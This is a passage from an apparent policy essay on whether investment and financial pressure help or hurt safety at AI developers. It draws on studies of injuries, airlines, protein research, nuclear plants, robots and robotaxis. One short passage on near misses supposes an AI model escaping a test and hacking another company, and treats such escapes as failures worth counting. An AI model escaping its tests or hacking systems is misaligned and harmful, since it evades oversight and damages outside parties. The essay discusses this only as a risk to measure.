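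Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Nolan reported that there were rumours the company had found a way to use AI to break encryption, but that Anthropic hadn't confirmed them and some experts thought they were overblown. Politics may also have played a part. Democrats had just won the House of Representatives and planned to make AI regulation a priority. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that asked for new laws, and a company can more easily ask for a law if it already does part of what the law would require.

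No regulator appears to have ordered any of these pauses, and investors don't seem to have demanded them. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened on November 30, but one morning's trading isn't enough to show that shareholders reward caution. The delay doesn't reduce current sales, and investors could have been reacting to the encryption rumours.

#### Could the companies afford it?

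If wealth made the pauses possible, their costs should be small relative to what the companies have. A rough comparison supports this:

| Decision | Estimated cost | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI investigates the July incident | $4–15 million of compute | 2 to 8 hours of its average compute spending in 2025 |
| OpenAI monitors its most capable models | 20% extra inference compute | At most a sixth less work from the same chips |
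| Anthropic moves staff in November | More than 100 people | About 2% of its employees |
| Anthropic delays training by six weeks | Perhaps $4 billion of revenue in a quarter | 3% of its cash and short-term investments in June |

The last figure is only an illustration. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second. At that growth rate, it would earn $24.4 billion in the next quarter, or about $20.5 billion if the delay set its growth back by six weeks. The true cost will probably come later, when the delayed model would have been on sale. But even a loss several times as large wouldn't endanger a company that held more than $130 billion.

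A company that can afford to pause may not choose to, and Anthropic's history shows that a company can wait without great wealth. Amodei has said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Anthropic held the model back to avoid setting off a race and lost its market lead as a result, NDTV reported. The company was young at the time and had not yet released a model. We have only Amodei's word for the motive, but the dates fit his account, since Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started the race.

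Amodei now writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points". Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says it doesn't always. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, argues that Anthropic abandoned its last binding safety commitment and soon afterwards raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's. If so, the company gave up a constraint while it was becoming richer, which is the opposite of what the affordability argument predicts.

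#### Did financial pressure keep the pauses short?

OpenAI had strong financial reasons to resume quickly. It was preparing for a possible share sale by 2027 and planned to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. The order in which it resumed work also fits a financial motive. Customer products never stopped, the models closest to release were paused for two weeks, and the largest run, probably the furthest from earning money, was paused the longest.

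But the order of the pauses doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. A company concerned only with safety might have chosen the same order, because the largest run could produce the most dangerous model. OpenAI also gave safety research priority when it moved Astra work to its more secure systems.

The rule for ending a pause is more informative. A company under financial pressure would want a fixed date so it could plan releases. Anthropic's teams returned to their old work in the spring when they met set criteria. Its November delay is meant to end in January, but the company says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. If it extends the delay while OpenAI releases a stronger model, that would be good evidence that safety can outweigh sales. We won't learn much if it starts training in January as planned, because the safety work may have been finished.

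The 14-day waiting period is the clearest case of competition limiting a precaution. Amodei proposes a law requiring 60 to 90 days, so he evidently thinks that would be safer. Anthropic has enough cash to wait that long, so the most likely reason for the shorter wait is fear of falling behind. More investment wouldn't remove that fear, since OpenAI can raise money too.

### When funding falls

A crash in AI investment might also reduce safety work, though people who worry about that investment sometimes hope for one. There has been no clear recent test of this. Private AI investment fell in 2022 and 2023, yet OpenAI made its 20% promise in 2023. It closed the Superalignment team in 2024, when investment was rising again.

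OpenAI made further changes in 2026 during a record boom. Early in the year it disbanded its mission alignment team and transferred its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that by July the company had merged its safety and research teams and its head of safety systems was leaving. According to press reports that OpenAI disputes, in July it also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks.

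A lack of money doesn't explain any of this, and the changes may not have reduced the amount of safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* noted that a central safety team can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. Spreading its members across the company might help, if they keep the time and authority to do the same work. The drawback of the July merger is that the safety teams now report, through their own boss, to the chief research officer, who is also responsible for producing new models.

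Anthropic's fall in market value is the closest thing to a recent downturn. Its value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and had fallen by about a third, to about $1.3 trillion, when it announced the November delay. It moved people to safety work after that fall. But a lower share price doesn't reduce a company's cash, and Anthropic had just raised about $81 billion. The fall would affect its funding only if it needed to sell more shares.

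A real shortage of cash could be much worse for safety, because developers have signed long contracts for chips. Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 and spends 60 on chip contracts it can't cancel, 8 on safety and 32 on everything else. If its income falls to 80, it still owes 60 for chips, which leaves 20 for the rest instead of 40. Even if it cuts safety and everything else in the same proportion, its safety budget falls from 8 to 4, while it keeps all its compute. It will also have fewer people for capability research, but AI agents can do a growing part of that work on chips it has to pay for anyway.

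Those chips could also help safety researchers. If customers leave, a developer will have computing capacity it can't sell, and letting a safety team use it would cost very little. In 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers had to compete for scarce chips. A downturn might ease that shortage but leave safety teams understaffed.

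## Evidence from other industries on money and safety

When Anthropic sold shares in November 2026, it gained cash and many new shareholders who expect growth, and it gave OpenAI another reason to raise money. Because all three happened at once, we can't tell from Anthropic's later decisions which of them mattered for safety. Economists have studied cash, shareholder expectations and rivalry separately in older industries, where there are many companies and accidents are common enough to count. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary harm.

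### Cash

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) asked whether workers get hurt more often when their employer is short of money. They matched the accounts of 2,251 US companies to injury records that employers must keep, which gave them 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces between 2002 and 2009.

Debt had the most consistent effect on injuries. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically differ), injuries rose by 5.6% the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5%. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, so it is less likely that the injuries caused the debt. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this pattern disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

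They then looked at three events that gave some companies cash, or took it away, for reasons unrelated to safety:

| Event | Companies affected | Injuries, scaled to a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those with foreign profits, which they could bring home at a 5.25% tax rate instead of 35% | 8.7% fewer | Not clearly different from zero in one check within industries |
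| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those with large debts falling due when banks stopped lending | 11.9% more | The two groups differed in industry and in earlier injury trends |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil companies that also owned other businesses | 8.4% fewer when prices rose | Only 19 companies |

The percentages are for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, which is larger than the change any of these events caused. One standard deviation is about 15% of a company's assets, and the tax holiday freed up little more than a quarter of that, so injuries fell by about 2.4%. The 11.9% may also be too high, because the coefficient and the size of the shock given in the paper imply about 9%. Still, the three events affected mostly different companies and all had effects in the same direction, which would be quite a coincidence if cash didn't matter.

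Cohn and Wardlaw think managers cut spending on safety when money is tight because the benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. They mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was very profitable at the time, so a rich company can still run a refinery on a tight budget.

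Later work supports the finding on debt. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became less safe when lenders stepped in after a company broke the terms of its loan. An older study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, but it used a small sample and counted inspectors' citations rather than injuries.

#### Airlines

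In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents, such as 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from a decrease of about 14% to a slight increase. The effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, which counts against the explanation that some managers are good at both profit and safety.

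The effect seems to come mostly from the smaller airlines, where the same increase in margin was associated with 14% to 19% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines, though the data were too limited to rule out an equal effect at every size. If the effect is weaker at the largest airlines, the reason may be that they can raise money more easily or that regulators watch them more closely.

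Rose also studied incidents, which are hazardous events that end without serious injury or damage. They were nearly 30 times as common as accidents. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, but at large airlines higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Rose's data can't show whether the more profitable large airlines had more close calls or were more honest about reporting them.

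Frontier developers look more like the large airlines. Anthropic is already so rich that another few billion dollars would probably do little for its safety. Extra money seems more likely to help a small robot maker waiting for its next round of funding. The finding on debt may matter more for frontier developers, because their long-term chip contracts are fixed costs, much like loan repayments. These commitments can leave a company with less freedom to spend after a boom, even if it has more cash.

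### Expectations

Stock analysts publish forecasts of a listed company's profit per share, and the share price can fall sharply if the company misses by a cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied companies that met or just beat the forecast, because they are the most likely to have strained to reach it. They used more than 35,000 yearly injury records from workplaces at 868 US companies from 2002 to 2011.

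Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that just beat earnings expectations than at other companies, according to Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* (UCLA Anderson Review) gives a range of 5% to 15% and defines "just beat" as exceeding expectations by no more than two cents a share. At the median company that just beat expectations, 1 worker in 24 had a recorded injury, compared with 1 in 27 at the median company elsewhere.

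Caskey and Ozel suggest that faster work and lower spending could explain the 12% gap in injuries. At companies under pressure, 10% more output per worker went with about 1% more injuries. At that rate, output per worker would have to more than double to produce the whole gap, so faster work probably explains only a small part of it. Spending cuts are harder to check because companies don't report what they spend on safety. Caskey and Ozel used unusual cuts in general spending as a substitute.

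Caskey and Ozel also had to infer pressure from whether a company met the forecast. A company that drove its workers hard but still missed the forecast ended up in the comparison group, while one that met it by luck counted as being under pressure. Both errors would tend to hide part of the true effect. But companies weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may differ in ways that Caskey and Ozel didn't measure.

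Pressure to meet forecasts did less harm where injuries cost the company more. Among companies that just met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence and 4.8% lower in states where insurance for injured workers was expensive. They were also lower at companies that relied on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

#### Later studies of financial pressure

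In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that accidents became 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's results deviated from its profit goal, in either direction (BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*). That complicates Rose's result, because an airline far below its goal would be safer than one just short of it. Perhaps managers stop cutting corners when they have no hope of reaching the goal.

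Research on other kinds of pressure mostly agrees with Caskey and Ozel, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Qian and colleagues (2023) found injury rates 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, investors who profit if the share price falls. Thomas and colleagues (2022) found that US companies close to their forecasts released 15% more toxic substances. The pollution result is especially relevant to AI because the people harmed were neither staff nor customers. Another study found that safety improved in the two years after private equity firms took companies off the stock market. Those companies no longer had forecasts to meet, but their new owners also wanted them to have a clean safety record when it was time to sell them.

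*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries and discuss safety more on their earnings calls. Scrutiny from analysts may therefore improve safety, even though being a cent away from an earnings target worsens it.

Anthropic has had both since its shares began trading. But an analyst can ask a factory for its injury numbers, which the law requires it to record. AI developers have no standard measure of safety, so an analyst will find it much easier to ask them why revenue missed the forecast.

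#### When cash and pressure arrive together

The effects of cash and pressure are similar in size and opposite in direction, so they could cancel out. Suppose a factory owner sells shares. The cash cuts injuries by 8% to 12%, as in Cohn and Wardlaw's three events. But the company now has forecasts to meet, and in a year when it only just meets them, injuries rise by 12%. If the effects multiply, the net result is between 1% fewer injuries and 3% more. Someone who compared investment with injuries at such companies would wrongly conclude that money has no effect on safety.

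### Rivalry

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists racing to publish protein structures. The field is well suited to measuring whether people cut corners, because scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data. These scores can reveal poor work even when the structure is important.

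Hill and Stein measured the importance of each project by using what scientists knew about the protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would get. Among 16,215 structures from universities and companies, projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were more likely to involve a race between teams than those at the 10th percentile (about 10% compared with 6%). Scientists also finished the more important projects about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

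Some of that gap could arise because important proteins are harder to work on, but adjusting for protein size reduced it by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also looked at 4,219 structures from publicly funded groups whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups cared less about being first and published papers on only 19% of their structures. The quality of their structures also fell as importance rose, but less steeply. The difference between the two slopes, 0.4 standard deviations, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of competition's effect on quality. It assumes that importance brings the same hidden difficulties for these groups and other scientists.

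The most direct comparison, however, found practically no difference in quality between teams working on the same protein as another team and those that weren't, though the competing teams finished about five months sooner. Hill and Stein reply that actual races are a poor measure of competition because scientists respond to the rivals they fear, who may not exist. They instead compared human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses, with similar proteins from other species. By that method, a 3.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of a race lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on human proteins being no harder to study well.

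#### Asking the scientists

A survey experiment by Hill and Stein avoids the problem that projects differ in difficulty. They asked some structural biologists to imagine a project that almost certainly had a rival, and others to imagine one that almost certainly didn't. Among the 309 who answered, those with a rival expected to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 months for those without. Those with a rival also planned fewer checks, but their score for checking was only 3.4% lower.

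Respondents said they would cut a project's time by a third but skip hardly any checks, which is odd. They may plan to work longer hours, or they may not like to admit what they would skip. Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in other fields, who said competition would shorten projects in every field and reduce checking in nearly all. About 8% of the people they contacted replied.

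The biologists hurried even though second place was worth quite a lot. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations. An AI developer that expects the winner to take nearly everything has a stronger reason to rush, as the race models predict. But AI developers can watch each other's releases and negotiate, while the biologists often didn't know whether they had a rival.

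#### Whether someone can repair the work later

Other scientists eventually redid the rushed structures and closed about three quarters of the gap in quality. On average, the best version of a structure appeared 4.1 years after the first. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total. It was expensive because improving a structure usually means running the whole experiment again. That cost may have changed since July 2021, when researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of AI-predicted structures (Hill and Stein (2026), *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

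Some faults in rushed AI work are much easier to fix than others. A developer can correct a badly written filter in an afternoon. If the fault comes from training, the developer may have to repeat the training, much as the biologists had to repeat their experiments. If the developer has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, it can't get the copies back. The protein results are a fair guide to the first two cases, but they understate the harm of rushing in the third.

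#### Do customers reward the safer company?

Competition could improve safety if customers chose the safer company, as Anthropic hopes when it talks of a race to the top. Airlines are not an encouraging precedent. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, writes that safety is arguably the most important quality of a flight, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly, which he attributes to market failures. An AI developer's customers find it even harder to judge safety, since a passenger can at least look up an airline's crashes.

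Evidence on whether safety pays in general is mixed. Cohn and Wardlaw found that listed companies were worth 6.1% less when their injury rate was one standard deviation higher, or about $99,000 less per injury. But Pagell and colleagues found, in 25 years of records for every organisation in Oregon, that those with better worker safety were less likely to survive, which most of the team hadn't expected (Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*). Both findings could be true, since a large listed company suffers when its safety record is poor, while a small firm fighting to stay open may gain more from saving money on safety.

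### Commercial owners and a strong regulator

A profit motive does not always make a dangerous industry more dangerous. After US states reorganised their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged prices set by regulators, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

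Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at nuclear reactors that utilities sold to commercial owners with changes over the same period at reactors that utilities kept. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold reactors also produced more electricity. Hausman noted in a 2011 version of the paper that supporters of the sales had predicted this, expecting commercial owners to work hard to avoid costly shutdowns.

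The sums involved make that plausible. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so a month's shutdown costs it about $29 million in sales. A utility with regulated prices could pass more of its costs on to customers. However, the threat of lost sales gives an owner much less reason to prevent a fault that might happen once in ten thousand years than to prevent faults that often stop a reactor.

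Ownership and pricing changed together, so Hausman's result can't be credited to either one alone. Utilities also chose which reactors to sell, and those might have improved anyway. A few years of data on about a hundred reactors can't show how likely a meltdown is, whatever their everyday safety record. Money may also have become tighter since the sales. In a 2014 summary of the research, Hausman noted that the reactors were ageing and some might struggle to stay profitable, which is when the injury studies would lead us to expect cuts.

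Most importantly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervised both groups of reactors, and its inspectors work at the plants. The study therefore shows that commercial owners can run reactors safely under a strict regulator, but not what they would do without one. The nearest equivalent to these inspectors at AI companies is outside evaluators, but they work there by invitation.

### Which AI risks are similar enough

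In the industries these studies cover, accidents were frequent, the company usually bore some of the cost, and outsiders could inspect. These conditions may not hold for AI, and the table shows roughly where they do.

| AI risk | Can we count the harm? | Who gets hurt? | Does anyone outside inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot injuries and self-driving crashes | Yes | Workers, passengers, passers-by | Yes, to varying degrees |
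| Costly mistakes in a business customer's work | Mostly, if customers report them | Paying customers | Mainly the customers themselves |
| Fraud with faked voices and video | Only partly | Strangers | Rarely before it happens |
| AI agents that break into other companies' systems | A few known cases | Mostly outsiders | Evaluators whom the developer invites |
| An engineered pandemic, or loss of control of advanced AI | No | Potentially everyone | Evaluators whom the developer invites |

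The evidence from other industries applies best to robots and vehicles, since the injury studies already include many workplaces full of machines. It also applies fairly well to mistakes that annoy business customers, because those customers can leave or sue.

The comparison with workplace injuries gets weaker when the victims are strangers to the company. Workers in dangerous jobs can demand higher pay, which is part of why injuries cost employers so much. Someone who loses their savings to a faked phone call has no similar leverage over the company that made the voice model. Fraud is therefore closer to the toxic releases, which increased under financial pressure, than to the injuries.

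We can't run this kind of study for catastrophic risk, because there have been no AI catastrophes and only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Rose had data on about 980 accidents and still couldn't be sure that profits mattered in the basic comparison.

#### Learning from near misses

One way around this is to count smaller failures instead, as Rose did with incidents. Rose also combined fatal and nonfatal accidents because they probably had the same causes, and whether anyone died was a matter of luck. The same might be true of some AI failures. A model that escapes from a test and hacks another company may do so for the same reasons that a later model escapes permanently, so such escapes seem worth counting.

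More money is much less likely to reduce some risks than others. Better training data might stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice without stopping a terrorist from using it to design a virus. If a company spent its new money on the failures its customers complain about, its safety record could improve every year while the chance of a catastrophe grew.

Reporting would also be a problem. The profitable large airlines in Rose's data reported more incidents, and a developer that looks hard for escapes will also find more of them. A developer might report no escapes because it is safe or because it hasn't looked hard for them.

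#### Which way the evidence probably errs

Applied to catastrophic risk, these studies probably overstate how much cash helps. Factory managers know roughly which precautions prevent injuries, so they can spend money on precautions that work. Nobody knows nearly as well which precautions work for advanced AI. The studies may also understate the harm from financial pressure. Caskey and Ozel found that pressure did less damage where injuries cost a company more, and a catastrophe costs a developer nothing until it happens.

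The people who run AI companies could be more careful than the managers in these studies, because a global catastrophe would harm them too. A manager who skips maintenance to meet a forecast doesn't usually expect to be hurt when the machine fails. Several AI executives have said publicly that they fear a global catastrophe. The personal danger would have less effect on an executive who believes that a rival will build the same system anyway.

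## Robot injuries, crashes and safety standards

Factories have used robots for decades, and US employers must record injuries, so economists can check whether workers get hurt more often when factories adopt robots. Such studies cover only ordinary workplace injuries, and they measure robots in use rather than investment, which can come years earlier.

### Factory robots

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) uses injury records that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, collected from about 80,000 workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. The records don't show which workplaces had robots, so Gihleb and colleagues estimated each local labour market's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 1990 and the number of robots per worker in each industry nationally. An area with many car factories, for example, counts as more exposed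 when carmakers across the country buy robots.

American companies might buy robots for reasons that also affect injuries, such as a rush of orders, so Gihleb and colleagues predicted American robot use from robot use in the same industries in nine European countries. They found that an extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers (one standard deviation) reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, or 16% of the average. The reduction was 28% in manufacturing, and there was no clear effect in other sectors. In the late 1990s, the areas that gained more robots after 2005 were not becoming safer faster than other areas, which makes it more likely that the robots were responsible.

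The number of robots per 1,000 workers rose from 1.34 to 1.71 during the study, which implies about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers, or 5%. Gihleb and colleagues put the savings at about $1.7 billion a year, but they applied the effect to all 153.5 million American workers after finding it only in manufacturing.

Injuries probably fell because robots took over heavy and repetitive work. An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people in very physical jobs by about 6%. If a factory has 20 welders, 4 of whom get hurt each year, and 80 other workers, 4 of whom also get hurt, its injury rate is 8 per 100 workers. If robots take over the welding, the rate falls to 5 per 100, whether the welders move to the factory's other jobs or lose their jobs.

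A lower injury rate can hide harm outside the factory. In the United States, deaths from drugs and alcohol rose by 10.5% for each standard deviation increase in an area's exposure to robots, and people reported more days of poor mental health. Gihleb and colleagues found no such effect on mental health in Germany, where robots displaced fewer workers, but disability there fell by 5%.

Robots also had no clear effect on the most serious injuries in the US, those that kept people off work, though employers may not report these reliably. Luo and colleagues, writing for VoxDev, found that industrial robots made workplaces in Chinese cities safer too.

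### Warehouse robots

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries, and the increase was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day (George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025)). Given those percentages, total injuries rise unless at least about two thirds of the injuries at a traditional warehouse are severe.

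Journalists and unions reported worse results. The investigative outlet Reveal found that serious injuries were 50% more common at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its other warehouses between 2016 and 2019, according to Engadget. OnLabor reported that a union coalition counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at the robotic sites in 2019, 54% more than at the others.

These findings seem to contradict the 40% fall in severe injuries, but the sources may define "serious" differently. For example, only some might count a strained shoulder that puts a worker on light duty for two weeks. Reveal and the unions also made simpler comparisons, and the robotic warehouses may have differed in other ways, such as by handling more orders.

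The most likely reason for the extra injuries is the pace of work. Amazon expected workers to grab and scan about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses, but as many as 400 in robotic ones, according to Carrier Management (2020). Robots that bring the goods to workers save them a lot of walking, and some workers wrote online that the job was "not physically exhausting". But unlike the factory robots, which took over the dangerous movements, the warehouse robots still leave workers to lift and twist. Doing this up to four times as often gives them many more chances to strain something.

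Amazon could have bought the same robots and set a lower target, but that would have made the investment less profitable. A company that needs to earn back the cost of its robots therefore has a reason to choose the faster pace. Companies trying to meet their profit forecasts faced a similar pressure, which raised injuries.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which raised $16 billion early in 2026, publishes unusually detailed crash data. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares them with human drivers in the same places:

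| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The Waymo figures come from reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, and include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human figures come from police records, leave out freeways, and are weighted toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is a peer-reviewed version of this comparison covering the first 56.7 million miles.

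Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. This correction is uncertain, but most of the difference remains without it. The human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

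The two analyses differ a lot in some cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes, while Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes. IIHS had little data for Austin, however. The analyses also count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo's adjustment for busy streets may explain some of the gap.

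A tougher comparison would be between Waymo's cars and new cars with human drivers. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* points out that the average human driver's car may be old and lack automatic braking. Waymo's cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). There is also too little data on deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three over the distance Waymo has driven.

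#### Safer cars and total harm

A low crash rate reduces total harm only if robotaxis replace other driving. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the ordinary driving it replaces. It therefore reduces the total number of injury crashes if at least 18% of its miles replace miles that people would have driven. The actual share is probably well above 18%, even though some passengers would otherwise have taken a train and the cars drive empty between trips.

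In this case, investment in deployment seems to reduce ordinary harm because the new product is much safer than the one it replaces. A chatbot that gives medical advice might also be safer than what it replaces, but nobody has data from 271 million comparable consultations to check this.

### What went wrong at Cruise

General Motors (GM) spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, its robotaxi company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car then began pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet.

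California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting how safe its cars were. Officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging when they first met. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

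The collision alone doesn't prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 89 for Waymo, including crashes with a human supervisor in the car. But only Waymo had provided its driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a rate for Cruise. Companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and requiring them to report both would cost them almost nothing.

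Waymo and Cruise both had wealthy parent companies, so a lack of money can't explain why their fates differed. One difference was that Waymo took more time. It began as a Google project in 2009, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and added San Francisco two years later. Cruise began in 2013, opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and was soon expanding to several other cities. GM had also told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and expectations like that discourage a company from waiting.

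The companies also treated outsiders differently. Lawyers Cruise hired to review its conduct blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. If Cruise had fully described the dragging on the first day, it might have kept the regulators' trust and its permits despite the fault in its software.

Money may still have helped Waymo, because few companies could pay for 11 years of development before carrying the public without a driver. But its $16 billion funding round can't explain the low crash rate that IIHS found, because the round came after that study ended in 2024. A parent company willing to wait probably did more for safety than a sudden large investment would have.

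### Why humanoid robots need new rules

Humanoid robots have attracted investment quickly but have no comparable safety record. Figure AI, an American humanoid maker, reached a valuation of $39 billion in September 2025, 15 times its value in early 2024, according to Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired* (2025). China has developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half of the world's total, and aims to be able to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

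Factories usually protect people from a robot arm either by fencing it off and cutting its power when someone opens the gate, or by limiting how fast it moves and how hard it can press on a person. Both methods work because the arm is bolted down and stops when it loses power.

A walking robot needs power to stay upright, and limits on the force of its arms don't protect people if it falls on them. Michele Silva, a safety engineer quoted in Humanoid Guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, warned that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 600 joules when it falls, roughly as much as a 6-kilogram weight dropped from 10 metres.

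The robot could crouch before switching off, but it would need working motors and software, and the software may be what caused the emergency. Fences avoid this problem. Humanoid Guide reported that Agility, an American manufacturer, already has humanoids working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car parts factory. But a large part of the reason to give a robot legs is to let it move freely among people, which it can't do in a cage.

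The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes the main safety standards for robots. When it proposed a new standard for balancing machines, ISO explained why none of the existing ones fitted:

| Standard | What it covers | Why it doesn't fit a humanoid in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Ignores the risks of a robot that moves around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes machines that must actively balance |
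| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Doesn't apply in industrial workplaces |

#### The ISO 25785-1 draft

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover any industrial mobile robot that could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels it has. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early version under review by the experts responsible for it (ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*). The project began in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group, said they aimed to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

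The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it won't cover robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. ISO plans a second part on how to install the robots it does cover safely for particular jobs. Robots in homes and shops come under ISO 13482, and a revision of it had reached its final draft by June 2026 (ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*).

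Franklin called the three-year schedule fast for a standard. More investment could shorten it a little by paying for tests of how robots fall, but experts from 17 countries would still need time to agree. Investment can make production much faster. China's 10,000-unit goal is due well over a year before the standard's planned publication, and China's own draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards also has a 2028 deadline. A funding boom can therefore put many more robots to work before rules for them exist, even if every manufacturer intends to follow those rules once they are written.

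Manufacturers can follow the draft standard before the final text is published, and a customer can require them to. But Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, complained in 2025 that the industry was in a "major humanoid hype cycle" and silent about safety, according to Tech Briefs (2025). Agility sells humanoids, so she had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, although strict rules might benefit a manufacturer that had already prepared for them.

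### The Figure AI lawsuit

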